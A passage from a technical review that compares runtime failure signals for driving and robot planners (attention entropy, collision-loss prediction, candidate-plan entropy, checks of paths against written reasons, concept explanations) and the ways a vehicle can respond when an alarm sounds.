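This alarm is far from a collision-avoidance system. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian was blocking the robot's path when NaVILA issued a command to move forward 75 centimetres. The laser-guided controller overrode the command and steered around the person. The attention alarm played no part in this, and nine steps would have been too slow.

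### The cost of reading attention weights

Jeong and colleagues measured a small slowdown from their method, although they claim it adds no computational overhead because the model computes attention weights anyway. On a workstation graphics card, the time per step rose from 583.5 to 603.3 milliseconds, or 3.4%, with no increase in memory. On the robot's own computer, the alarm added about 0.05 seconds to a call of roughly four seconds.

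Attention weights may not be available after they are computed, because optimised code avoids storing them. With eight frames of 729 image tokens each, one head has 34 million weights between image tokens. At two bytes per weight, all 1,024 heads would need about 70 gigabytes. *FlashAttention* (2022) processes queries and keys in small blocks and updates the output after each block, without saving the full set of weights. This made attention two to four times as fast as the standard method. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports a memory saving of 10 to 20 times, depending on input length.

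A monitor can rebuild the weights for the heads it needs. As *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) explains, FlashAttention keeps one number for each query, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

L = log Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

The weight on token j is then

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d − L)

Rebuilding the attention matrix requires only the products of queries and keys, without the weighted sum of the values. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) notes that these two operations take the same amount of computation. Repeating the query-key products for three of 1,024 heads would therefore add about 0.15% to the matrix arithmetic of attention, plus some time for moving data. Using every head would add about 50%.

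For the entropy of a single query's attention over all tokens, a monitor does not even need the separate weights. Substituting the expression for aⱼ into Shannon's formula, with natural logarithms, gives

H = L − q·k̄ / √d

where k̄ is the average of the keys, weighted by attention. Optimised code can compute k̄ by using the keys in place of the values. Jeong and colleagues would still need the weights themselves, because they combine the weights for all the patches in a frame before taking the entropy.

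The claim of low overhead is therefore plausible for three heads, but Jeong and colleagues do not state whether the version of NaVILA without the alarm used optimised attention. If it used the slower standard method, the reported 19.8 milliseconds leaves out the time lost by giving up optimised attention. Peak memory was only 18.7 gigabytes, so the timing test evidently did not keep the weights of all the heads.

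The same difficulty has appeared in a driving model. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) tried to change the attention of Alpamayo-R1, which writes a short explanation before it plans a path. Their modification reached the part that produces the path but not the part that writes the explanation, which ran on optimised code that lacked the input they were editing. *VLG-Drive* (2026) shows that attention weights can be recovered in a car planner. The study repeated the planner's attention calculations to obtain the weights for every layer, head and query, and the recomputed outputs matched the originals to within 0.00002. It analysed a finished model and did not turn the analysis into an alarm.

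### Using the location of attention

A robot-arm study suggests that where attention falls may be more useful than how widely it spreads. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to weight attention by its influence on the next action, then added up the share on each object. It tracked four shares over time: those on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper. Unlike entropy, these shares distinguish attention fixed on the right object from attention fixed on the wrong one.

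The monitor compares this record with a successful run of the same task. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the timeline so that a slow but correct run still matches. The robot stops if the mismatch stays above a threshold for three seconds. Darwish and colleagues set the threshold from successful runs only, aiming for false stops in 5% of them. In simulation with four robot models, the monitor stopped 87%, 87%, 96% and 100% of failed runs, and 3% to 5% of successful ones. Without time warping, detection on one model fell from 96% to 60%.

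Attention was only part of the reason for this success. When Darwish and colleagues applied the same comparison to the arm's actions, without reading the model's internals, it detected 72% to 100% of failures. On three of the four models, the two signals differed by at most one detected failure. Attention did clearly better only on the fourth, OpenVLA, where it detected 58 of 67 failures against about 48 for the actions. Tracking only the share of attention on the named objects, without comparing it with a reference run, detected 40% to 82% of failures.

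The method would be hard to use in a car because it relies on a successful example of a similar task. The simulated objects always started in the same places, whereas traffic never repeats that exactly. Attention was normal in most of the failures the method missed. The arm attended to the correct object but failed to grasp it. A car could also attend to a cyclist and misjudge the gap.

### Attention heads in driving models

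No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an alarm based on selected attention heads. Jeong and colleagues' selection method would not transfer directly, because it needs an instruction whose words follow the order of the route. DrivoR receives only a short driving command, and PlanT 2.0 compresses the planned route into a single token. An engineer would need another way to choose heads, such as by how much attention each gives to a vehicle the planner should yield to.

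Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared ways of combining the attention weights from PlanT's 64 heads. Adding the weights over all heads and layers identified more of the objects that affected the plan than rollout did, which multiplies the weights from layer to layer. They suggest that some relevant objects receive strong attention in only a few heads or layers, and that addition preserves these strong weights while rollout tends to lose them. Selecting heads might therefore help. But irrelevant objects also received isolated peaks of attention, and the study did not score the heads separately, so it is unknown whether any single head's attention can reliably identify the relevant objects.

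*VLG-Drive* gives more encouraging evidence that attention can matter to a plan. The strip of the scene along the vehicle's reference path held 2.19% of the planner's image cells but received 12.89% of the attention, about six times its proportional share. Replacing selected cells with the average for the same camera changed the planned path, which indicates that the planner relied on a small set of places along its route.

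Prasad and colleagues' experiment suggests that an engineer might examine Alpamayo-R1's late layers first. They increased the attention on the vehicle ahead in 50 simulated lane-change scenes. Doing so in the first eight of the model's 36 layers moved the planned path by an average of only 2.0 centimetres, while doing so in every layer moved it by 67.6 centimetres, with most of the effect coming from the late layers. But the path also depends on random numbers that the model draws for each plan. In a test on three scenes, a new draw alone moved the path by an average of 3.23 metres, about 30 times the effect of increasing attention in the last eight layers. Even if an alarm monitored the right heads, it could miss a bad path caused mainly by the random draw.

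## Rival signals: collision predictors, disagreeing plans, concepts and stated reasons

Attention weights describe how a planner combines its inputs, not the path it produces. Other research groups have looked for warning signs closer to the plan. They have trained a small network to predict collisions from a planner's internal features, measured how much its candidate paths differ, compared its path with its stated reasons, and built human-readable concepts into the planning process. Each approach needs something that attention entropy doesn't, such as examples of failures or a model that generates text, and each misses some errors.

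### CATPlan: predicting the collision loss

During training, a loss function compares a network's output with the correct answer and returns a larger number for a worse output. No correct answer is available while a car is driving, so loss prediction trains a second, smaller network to estimate the loss from the first network's internal features. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to camera-based planners. The first version of the paper calls the monitor CATPlan, and a later, extended version calls it RiskMonitor.

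A planner such as UniAD learns from many loss terms at once. CATPlan predicts only the collision loss, which is positive when the planned path brings the vehicle too close to where another road user really went. The size of this loss is a poor guide to the severity of a crash, because it adds up overlapping areas and ignores speed. Xiong and colleagues therefore reduced the task to a yes-or-no question:

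y = 1 if L_collision > 0, otherwise y = 0

CATPlan estimates the probability that y equals 1. Its inputs are the planning token, from which the planner computes its path, and one motion token for each road user the planner has detected. A cross-attention layer relates the plan to the road users. The planner stays frozen, so an engineer can add the monitor without retraining the planner.

Collisions are rare in recorded driving. On nuScenes, about 8% of UniAD's plans and 6% of VAD's had a positive collision loss, and some of these only came within a safety margin of another road user. To keep safe plans from dominating training, the team trained four copies of the monitor, each with about three safe plans for every collision instead of twelve.

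Xiong and colleagues tested CATPlan on nuScenes and in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that photorealistically reconstructs nuScenes scenes and puts another road user in the planner's way. That road user is stationary, approaches head-on or comes from the side. The team compared CATPlan with two simpler methods. The first uses a Gaussian mixture to check the planned path against the planner's own forecasts of where other road users will go. The second is a small network that receives the planning token but no motion tokens.

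| Test | Measure | Gaussian mixture | Planning token only | CATPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | AUROC | 0.494 | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| NeuroNCAP | Average precision | 43.1% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| nuScenes, VAD | AUROC | 0.612 | 0.788 | 0.922 |
| nuScenes, VAD | Average precision | 7.8% | 17.2% | 43.2% |

Average precision is the precision averaged over all detection rates. For a random ranking, it roughly equals the share of plans that collide, which was 46% in NeuroNCAP. CATPlan's average precision there is 55% higher in relative terms than the Gaussian mixture's, but the mixture did no better than chance. CATPlan's relative gain over the network that receives only the planning token is 18%.

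For UniAD on nuScenes, CATPlan had almost the same AUROC as the planning-token network (0.803 against 0.804) but a higher average precision (36.7% against 27.1%). Information about other road users therefore helped mainly at the top of the ranking, where an alarm would operate. With the threshold set to catch half of the collisions, 31% of alarms for UniAD and 46% for VAD were correct, which implies false alarms on about 10% and 4% of safe plans. To catch every collision, the monitor would have to flag nearly every plan.

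The attribution statistics that Yang and colleagues computed for UniAD on the same recordings had an AUROC of 0.770. The two studies define collisions differently, so the 0.03 gap between this and CATPlan's AUROC means little. The difference in computation is much clearer, since an attribution map for UniAD took 21 minutes and CATPlan needs one pass through a small network.

The later version adds explicit geometry. Its monitor, RiskMonitor-G, computes

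risk = r(tokens) + maxⱼ rⱼ

where r(tokens) is a score from the planning and motion tokens and rⱼ is a score for road user j, based on how that road user's predicted path lies relative to the plan. Taking the maximum lets one dangerous vehicle raise the alarm however many harmless ones are nearby. Tested on four planners with nuScenes, RiskMonitor-G had a higher AUROC than every rival method, including deep ensembles, and caught half of the collisions with a precision of 47% to 63%.

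Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitor to the brakes in NeuroNCAP, so that the car stopped when the predicted risk was high. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, or to 26.5% with a version that used only the tokens. This is better evidence than any AUROC because acting on the alarms reduced collisions. But NeuroNCAP consists of dangerous scenarios, so the result doesn't show how often the car would brake needlessly on an ordinary drive.

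CATPlan cannot account for a road user that the planner has failed to detect, because there is no motion token for it. In one example, UniAD did not detect a bus in front of the vehicle, and CATPlan rated the plan safe. In another, UniAD detected a vehicle coming from the side but planned to go straight, and CATPlan predicted the collision. A signal from inside the planner ought to catch this second kind of error, where the planner has the right information but does not act on it.

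The monitor also transfers poorly to new drives. In one experiment on UniAD, its average precision was 67% on plans held back from the training set and 32% on the test drives. In NeuroNCAP, performance was nearly perfect when training and test plans came from the same drive, even if the type of danger differed. This suggests that the monitor partly learned to recognise places. On nuScenes, the poor transfer may also be because UniAD was trained on the drives that supplied CATPlan's examples, and its features may differ on roads outside its training data.

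### Centaur: entropy over candidate plans

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty in a planner's choice of path. The planner, Hydra-MDP, works somewhat like DrivoR, but it scores a fixed list of 8,192 paths and follows the one with the highest score. Its choice is uncertain when the scores are spread over several courses of action rather than concentrated on one.

Plain entropy over the whole list would be misleading because many paths are almost identical. A planner firmly set on going straight gives high scores to a great many nearly straight paths, and the entropy is high although there is nothing to decide. Cluster entropy groups the paths by direction first:

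1. Draw 100 candidates from the list, favouring those that tend to score well.
2. Choose five of them as anchors: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. Assign each candidate to the nearest anchor.
4. Add up the predicted scores in each group to get S₁ to S₅.
5. Convert the sums to shares and take their Shannon entropy.

pₐ = Sₐ / (S₁ + … + S₅)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

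With natural logarithms, H ranges from 0 to ln 5, or about 1.61. Sima and colleagues treat a value above 0.8, about half the maximum, as a warning. Two invented scenes show how this works.

| Direction | Open road: summed score | Open road: share | Roundabout: summed score | Roundabout: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Slight left | 3 | 0.06 | 16 | 0.40 |
| Forward | 40 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.05 |
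| Slight right | 5 | 0.10 | 18 | 0.45 |
| Sharp right | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Cluster entropy | | 0.73 | | 1.18 |

The open road's entropy is below the threshold and the roundabout's is above it. But a tie between two directions, with zero probability on the other three, has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and would raise no alarm. The roundabout crosses the threshold because the three unlikely directions together contribute 0.45. Because the scores are added rather than averaged, the number of candidates in each direction also affects H. If 90 candidates point forward, 10 point slightly left and all have the same score, H is 0.33, even though the planner rates both directions equally.

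Grouping paths by direction can also hide disagreement about speed. When a pedestrian waits at the kerb, the important choice is between braking and driving on, but both paths will often belong to the forward group.

Sima and colleagues tested the warning on NAVSIM, counting a frame as a failure when Hydra-MDP's plan scored zero. Cluster entropy flagged 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. Only 15.6% of frames were failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right on 84.4% of them. Out of 1,000 frames, the warning would catch 98 of 156 failures and raise about 206 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 24% and a precision of 32%. Entropy over the 100 candidates without grouping did almost as well, detecting 61.7% of failures with an accuracy of 70.4%.

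These figures are hard to reconcile with the planner's other results. Hydra-MDP averaged 90.3 out of 100 on the same test set, but the average could not have exceeded 84.4 if 15.6% of frames had scored zero. Its sub-scores for collisions and the drivable area imply that at most about 4% of frames scored zero. With so few failures, only about one alarm in ten would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

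The false-alarm rate is also in doubt. In another test, the team replaced each flagged plan with a cautious stock path, and the progress sub-score fell from 86.5 to 8.2. Even if the stock paths made no progress, a fall that large would require alarms on at least 78% of frames, whereas the detection test implies alarms on about 30%.

The main purpose of cluster entropy in *Centaur* is to change the planner while the vehicle drives, a technique called test-time training. For each frame, the system computes the gradient of H with respect to the weights θ of the decoder that scores the paths. It stores the gradients from the last four frames, g₁ to g₄, and before the next plan it takes one small step that should lower the entropy:

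θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

The learning rate η is 0.0001. The update tends to lower the score of a path that scores well above others in the same direction. At one roundabout, Hydra-MDP initially selected a slight-left path that would have led the car the wrong way into oncoming traffic. That path had a high score, but the average for slight-left paths was low. After the update, the planner selected a slight-right path.

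Test-time training raised the average NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 92.6 and the time-to-collision sub-score from 93.9 to 98.0. Entropy computed without grouping paths by direction reached 91.8, so most of the gain does not depend on that grouping. On the public leaderboard, over three training runs each, *Centaur* averaged 92.10 with a standard deviation of 0.33, and a version that grouped paths by their predicted sub-scores averaged 91.87. In a set of difficult scenes, the score at seven roundabouts rose from 32.6 to 76.5, but in 11 scenes that required yielding, for example to pedestrians, it fell from 71.6 to 59.3. All of these tests were open-loop.

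Test-time training that lowers entropy makes a planner more certain of its choice, which helps only if the better option already has most of the support. Sima and colleagues show a case in which Hydra-MDP was confidently wrong and the update did not change its choice. A confident error also triggers no alarm, because the entropy is low from the start. Test-time training may also remove the warning signal, since low entropy after an update may reflect the update rather than an easy scene.

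Test-time training based on the sub-score grouping raised Hydra-MDP's time per plan from 244 to about 312 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Computing the entropy for that grouping and looking up a stock path, without any training, added about 12 milliseconds.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 is a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, like the robot's NaVILA, but for driving. At each planning step, it takes in camera images, the vehicle's recent motion and a fixed written prompt. It writes a short chain of thought that names a manoeuvre and a reason for it, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red. Then it outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

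*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses the model's text as a specification for its path. If the model writes that it will keep its lane but the path crosses into the next one, a monitor can detect the error without knowing whether the text or the path is right. The check applies to the finished path, so it could also catch a bad path caused by an unlucky random draw.

The text is useful as a specification only if it is sound. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path from simulated scenes and judged by hand whether each text matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and was logically coherent. Fifty texts failed, and 43 of those cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle directly ahead that was really in the adjacent lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping the lane, 61 were sound, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were.

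A model's stated reasoning may be sound and still not be the real reason for its plan. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which reasoning causally influenced actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in ORION. In a model like ORION, a mismatch between the stated reasoning and the plan would be weaker evidence that planning had failed.

Comparing text with a path is hard because a curve in the road can hide a movement within the lane. In one scene, the text described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's initial heading because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the vehicle had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text described.

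Yu and colleagues therefore built a lane-aware monitor, which uses a detailed map. It lists the routes the vehicle could take from its present position and selects the one closest to the planned path:

route = argminⱼ Σₖ eₖⱼ²

Here eₖⱼ is the sideways distance between point k on the path and the lane centre of route j. The monitor gives these distances, the speeds and the written reasoning to a judge, usually a language model, which rates their consistency from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises the alarm. Because the monitor selects the route that best fits the path, if a vehicle takes a wrong turn, the monitor could match it to the lane of the wrong road. The judge may still notice the wrong turn, because it also receives the route's change of heading.

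The main test used the 100 pairs with sound texts, in which human annotators had rated 9 paths unsafe and 91 safe. Yu and colleagues tried four judges and compared the monitor with three that do not use the text: two versions of the image-reconstruction monitor SelfOracle, and a headway rule that raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the vehicle could reach within two seconds. They also tested a simple text-based monitor that matches phrases with types of motion.

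| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Phrase matching | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | not measured |
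| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | not measured |
| Two-second headway | 4 | 33 | not measured |

The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths with every judge, but it also flagged 20% to 42% of the safe ones. Because there were only nine unsafe paths, the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 40% to 97%. In a second set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the monitor flagged a smaller share, 7 to 10 paths depending on the judge, compared with 1 or 2 for SelfOracle and 4 for the headway rule.

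Better judges would not remove most of the false alarms. The human annotators found that 19 of the 91 safe paths did not match their texts, so a monitor that detected mismatches perfectly would still raise 19 false alarms. A driver who announces a lane change and then stays in the lane is inconsistent but often safe. The monitor would also miss two of the nine unsafe paths, because the annotators found that those two matched their texts.

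Excluding unsound texts makes the detection rate look better than it would be in use. Of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 pairs, 8 came with texts that the annotators had rejected. A vehicle that relied on this check for every plan would have no annotator to screen the texts, so the monitor could miss a dangerous path because it matches an equally dangerous intention in the text.

Speed is also a problem because the model produces ten plans a second. Only the judge Jev 1.14 came close to that rate, and it raised the most false alarms. It returns a probability for each rating instead of writing text. A slower monitor could check only some of the plans, which might be enough because successive plans overlap by several seconds. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, requiring two consecutive flags increased the share of alarms that matched a real inconsistency from 58% to 88% but reduced the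 share of inconsistencies detected from 88% to 60%.

SelfOracle's three detections may be partly due to the simulator, AlpaSim. AlpaSim reconstructs its scenes from real drives, and its images become distorted when the car leaves the recorded route. SelfOracle reacts to distorted images, so it can detect an off-course car from distortion that would not occur on a real road. Yu and colleagues call their baselines simple reference points, and a stronger monitor that ignores the text might have done better.

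### CW-Net and the cyclist on the test track

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) in *Nature* in 2026. It describes the planner's view of the scene in familiar terms. According to Piacente's *Un nuevo sistema permite predecir cuándo un coche autónomo puede cometer un error*, the system accompanies the chosen path with concepts such as "vehicle stopped ahead" or "cyclist nearby". These concepts are part of the planning process, whereas a separate network that explained each decision afterwards could give a plausible reason unrelated to the plan.

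The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes labelled with concepts. They also trained it to reproduce the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the vehicle drive worse.

On a private test track, a Motional robotaxi repeatedly stopped as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had recognised the cyclist and decided to brake, but CW-Net's concepts showed that it had done neither. The planner was not correctly configured to recognise the cyclist and had chosen a path that could have ended in a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency braking system intervened when it got too close.

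From the outside, these stops looked like good driving. The same confusion could affect tests of any monitor. If researchers count only collisions as failures, they will label such a run safe and count a correct alarm about the planner's mistake as false. To avoid this, they would need to judge the planner's path before emergency braking changes it.

In a second study, participants saw situations recorded on Las Vegas streets and predicted what the vehicle would do. Those who received CW-Net's explanations predicted more accurately, and Piacente reports that the benefit was especially important in surprising situations. MIT News quotes Eoin Kenny, one of the researchers, as saying that such real-time feedback is valuable for testing the system during deployment.

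These results concern people's understanding of the vehicle, not automatic alarms. A safety driver who knows that the planner has missed a cyclist can slow down or take over, and an engineer has a clue about what to repair. A driverless car would need a rule in place of the safety driver. For example, it could raise an alarm when a separate sensor detects a cyclist within 20 metres and the planner's cyclist concept is inactive. The rule would need the separate sensor because an inactive concept is suspicious only if something else indicates that a cyclist is there.

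A concept can also be active while the plan is bad, for example if the planner recognises a cyclist but misjudges the gap. If no concept in the list describes a hazard, such as a fallen power line, the display may not indicate it at all.

### What each signal needs and what it can miss

| Signal | What it needs | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | Attention weights from the planner | Attention concentrated on the wrong object; a sound focus followed by a bad path |
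| CATPlan | Examples of colliding plans; the planner's internal features | Road users that the planner did not detect; drives unlike the training examples |
| Centaur | Many scored candidate paths | Confident errors; disagreement about speed |
| Check of path against reasoning | A model that writes reasons; a detailed map; a fast judge | Dangerous plans that match their stated reasons |
| CW-Net | Scenes labelled with concepts; a changed planner; someone to interpret the concepts | Hazards outside the list of concepts; misjudged gaps |

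These requirements limit which vehicles could use each signal. DrivoR produces scored candidate plans but no written reasons, so cluster entropy could work on it with little change, but a check on stated reasons could not. UniAD has the motion tokens that CATPlan uses, but DrivoR's 64 registers do not correspond to individual road users. Attention entropy can in principle be computed in any transformer planner, and it needs failure examples only to set the alarm rule.

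The cyclist on the test track shows how most of these signals can miss a planner's mistake. If the planner has not recognised the cyclist, CATPlan may have no token from which to predict the collision. Centaur's candidates may all favour driving straight on, which would keep the entropy low. A written reason such as "keep lane since the road is clear" would match the path. Attention might be concentrated on the empty lane, or on the cyclist without affecting the plan. CW-Net's concepts exposed the mistake to people who could see the cyclist for themselves. The emergency brake worked because it did not depend on the planner's decision.

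The signals are more likely to complement one another when the planner has detected a hazard but handled it badly. If its plans are split between passing a van on the left and on the right, cluster entropy may rise. If it has settled on a path that will clip the van, CATPlan may detect this from the geometry. If it writes that it will wait but then pulls out, the check of its actions against its stated reasoning applies. It is unknown whether attention entropy would detect any such case that the others miss.

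No published study appears to have compared any of the four signals directly with attention entropy. Xiong and colleagues used rules, Gaussian mixtures and measures of output uncertainty as baselines, Sima and colleagues used other measures computed from the candidates' scores, and Yu and colleagues used SelfOracle and the headway rule. The detection rates cannot be used to compare the signals either, because each covers a different kind of case. The robot alarm's 42% to 45% is for whole runs that left a route, Centaur's 63% is for single frames with a score of zero, and the lane-aware monitor's 78% is for nine hand-labelled paths.

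UniAD would suit a direct comparison because it is a transformer and researchers have already tested both CATPlan and attribution entropy on its nuScenes plans. A study would still need to record UniAD's attention entropy on the same plans and measure whether adding it to CATPlan's score improves collision prediction on new drives.

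## What the vehicle does when the alarm sounds

An alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle then does something safer than its original plan. The vehicle's options depend on how much time is left and whether the alarm indicates where the danger is.

### From a wrong prediction to a dangerous path

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a junction and travelling towards it at 10 metres a second (36 km/h). A cyclist on a side road is 16 metres from the same junction and approaching at 4 metres a second. If neither slows down, they will meet there in four seconds.

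The car detects the cyclist correctly. Its prediction network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the cyclist stopping at the line and 0.2 to the cyclist riding on. The planner uses only the more likely prediction, finds a gap at the junction and outputs a path that crosses at full speed, but the cyclist does not stop.

| Point in the sequence | Distance to crossing | Time left | What a monitor could check |
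|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 m | 4.0 s | Whether several detectors agree about the cyclist |
| Prediction | Just under 40 m | Just under 4.0 s | How far apart the cyclist's predicted paths are |
| Plan | 39 m | 3.9 s | Whether the path is safe if the cyclist rides on |
| Cyclist visibly fails to brake | 20 m | 2.0 s | Whether the cyclist's movement matches the prediction |
| Last chance for hard braking | 6 m | 0.6 s | Whether the two will touch at their present velocities |

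Detection, prediction and planning all happen within about a tenth of a second, so a monitor saves little time by checking one rather than another. Waiting for the cyclist's movement to reveal the error takes much longer. Attention entropy is available as the planner computes the path, with about 3.9 seconds left. A rule that waits for nine passes in a row, like the mobile robot's, would leave about three seconds.

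Comparing the detectors' outputs would not help here, because the car has recognised the cyclist and the detectors would agree. A monitor also could not compare predicted paths for a planner such as DrivoR, which makes no separate prediction for each road user.

This car stops in 16.7 metres with gentle braking at 3 m/s² and in 6.3 metres with hard braking at 8 m/s². *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher et al., 2025) cites human reaction times of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds and a benchmark of 0.1 seconds for automated vehicles. If the alarm sounds two seconds before the car would reach the crossing point, an automated system that meets the benchmark still has 19 metres left after reacting, enough to stop with gentle braking. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 5 metres left, and even with hard braking the car reaches the crossing point at about 16 km/h.

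### Carrying uncertainty into the plan

The vehicle can respond to a warning by leaving the planner in control and giving it the uncertainty as a number. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for object detection. SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system's limitations or foreseeable misuse. In the paper's main example, the detector reports a street sweeper as a traffic cone because of the sweeper's striped uniform. The error matters because a planner can safely pass closer to a cone than to a person, who may step sideways.

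A deep ensemble of five copies of the object detector YOLOv5 processes each camera image. The system matches their detections and averages the probabilities they give to each of 11 categories. YOLOv5 makes a separate yes-or-no judgement for every category, so the score adds up 11 two-way entropies:

E = −Σ_c [p_c log p_c + (1 − p_c) log(1 − p_c)]

Here p_c is the average probability for category c. If only d of the five copies detect the object, a penalty raises the score:

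E* = E · [1 + 0.1 · (5 − d)]

Suppose the averages are 0.5 for a person, 0.4 for a cone and 0 for everything else. With natural logarithms, E is 1.37. If only two copies detected the object, E* is 1.78.

The planner surrounds each object with a potential field, a zone in which a path's penalty rises as the path gets closer to the object. The score sets the size of the zone. The sizes below are for an object that the detector reports as a cone.

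| E* | Treatment | Length of zone | Width of zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | As a cone | 8 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | As a person | 15 m | 1.5 m |
| Above 1.6 | As a person, with an extra margin | 23 m | 2.5 m |

With a score of 1.78, the car would give the apparent cone more room than it gives a clearly recognised pedestrian. It would not have to stop or identify the object. Peng and colleagues recommend switching to a reduced driving mode or pulling over only if the overall risk is too high.

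On a 538-frame video of the staged scene, the warnings were 97.7% accurate. On PeSOTIF, a set of about 4,000 objects in difficult images, accuracy was 90.0% and the false-alarm rate for high-uncertainty objects was 10.8%. The team then fed recorded detections to a planner that steered a simulated car at 15 metres a second. In one case, the detector reported a cone before a person. A planner that used only the object's category drove straight past the person, while one that used entropy moved aside.

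That test had only four cases. In the two where the category was wrong, entropy stayed high throughout. A confident mistake, with low entropy, would have left the zone at the size used for a cone.

The 2022 system covers only perception, so it would not help with the cyclist at the junction. Peng and colleagues left the entropy of predictions and plans to later work. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy*, have since measured the spread of predicted paths, though for a different purpose. Their score for one road user is

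E = Σ_t { [Σ_{i≠j} cᵢ · cⱼ · dᵢⱼ(t)²] / [Σⱼ cⱼ · lⱼ(t)] }

where cᵢ is the confidence in predicted path i and dᵢⱼ(t) is the distance between paths i and j at time t. The term lⱼ(t) is the squared distance that path j covers in one time step, and dividing by its average is meant to remove the effect of speed.

Trajectory entropy is not a Shannon entropy, despite its name, because it contains no logarithm. If the confidences sum to 1, the top line is proportional to the variance of the predicted positions. An advantage of this measure is that it takes into account how far apart the paths are. Two equally likely paths have a Shannon entropy of 1 bit whether they are 4 centimetres or 4 metres apart, but their trajectory entropy is high only when they are 4 metres apart.

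At a moment when the cyclist's two predicted paths are 4 metres apart, confidences of 0.8 and 0.2 add 0.8 × 0.2 × 4² = 2.56 to the top line, while confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.16. This score, too, would therefore be low for a prediction that is confident but wrong.

Zhang and colleagues added the score to GameFormer, a planner that revises every road user's possible paths in rounds, each time using the previous round's predictions for the others. With the score, GameFormer stops revising its predictions for any road user whose trajectory entropy is below a threshold and continues revising the rest. This directs computation to the road users whose paths are still uncertain, but it does not directly make the car more cautious.

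In open-loop tests on Waymo scenarios, the collision rate fell from 4.39% to 2.65%. In closed-loop tests, the success rate rose from 82.25% to 87.25%. On randomly chosen nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the driving score rose from 79.31 to 92.38 out of 100.

The thresholds were 0.65–0.8 for planning on Waymo, 4.1–4.3 for prediction on Waymo, and 25–40 on nuPlan. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to nuPlan's longer horizon of eight seconds instead of five. But their Waymo prediction test also covers eight seconds, so something else must contribute. An engineer using this score as an alarm would have to set a separate threshold for each task.

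### Handing control to another plan

When an alarm sounds, the car can instead discard its original plan. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed a network called SPARQ for when the car has failed to detect a road user. Ideally, the car would construct plausible scenes that include the missing road user, score its plan in each and search for a better one. That is too slow to do while driving, so the team did the work in advance.

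SPARQ learned to classify a path as safe, risky or safety-critical using recorded nuPlan scenes. A road user was deleted from each scene, and a planner produced paths for the incomplete scene. The road user was then restored, and the paths were scored against a ranked list of rules, with avoiding collisions first and staying on the road second. SPARQ's inputs are the incomplete scene, the path, and the position and velocity of the missing road user. It rates about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds and needs another 0.006 seconds to propose a safer one.

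Chakraborty and colleagues compared SPARQ with reachability methods, which use worst-case assumptions about the missing road user. One such method rejects any path that enters an area the road user could reach. The results for safety-critical paths on held-out scenes were as follows.

| Method | Dangerous paths detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachable area, with acceleration | 99% | 30% |
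| Reachable area, constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

The reachability methods detect at least as many dangerous paths, but most of the paths they reject are not safety-critical. In the two scenes the team examined closely, the only safe option under the reachable-area check was a complete stop. SPARQ changed lanes in one scene, and in the second, where it had a kerb on one side and a car on the other, it drove off the road to get around the missed vehicle.

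SPARQ needs a separate monitor to report where the missing road user is. The test supplied the true position and velocity, which a real monitor could only estimate. An attention-entropy alarm provides no position, so it could not trigger this kind of repair. It could trigger only a response that does not require knowing where the danger is, such as slowing down.

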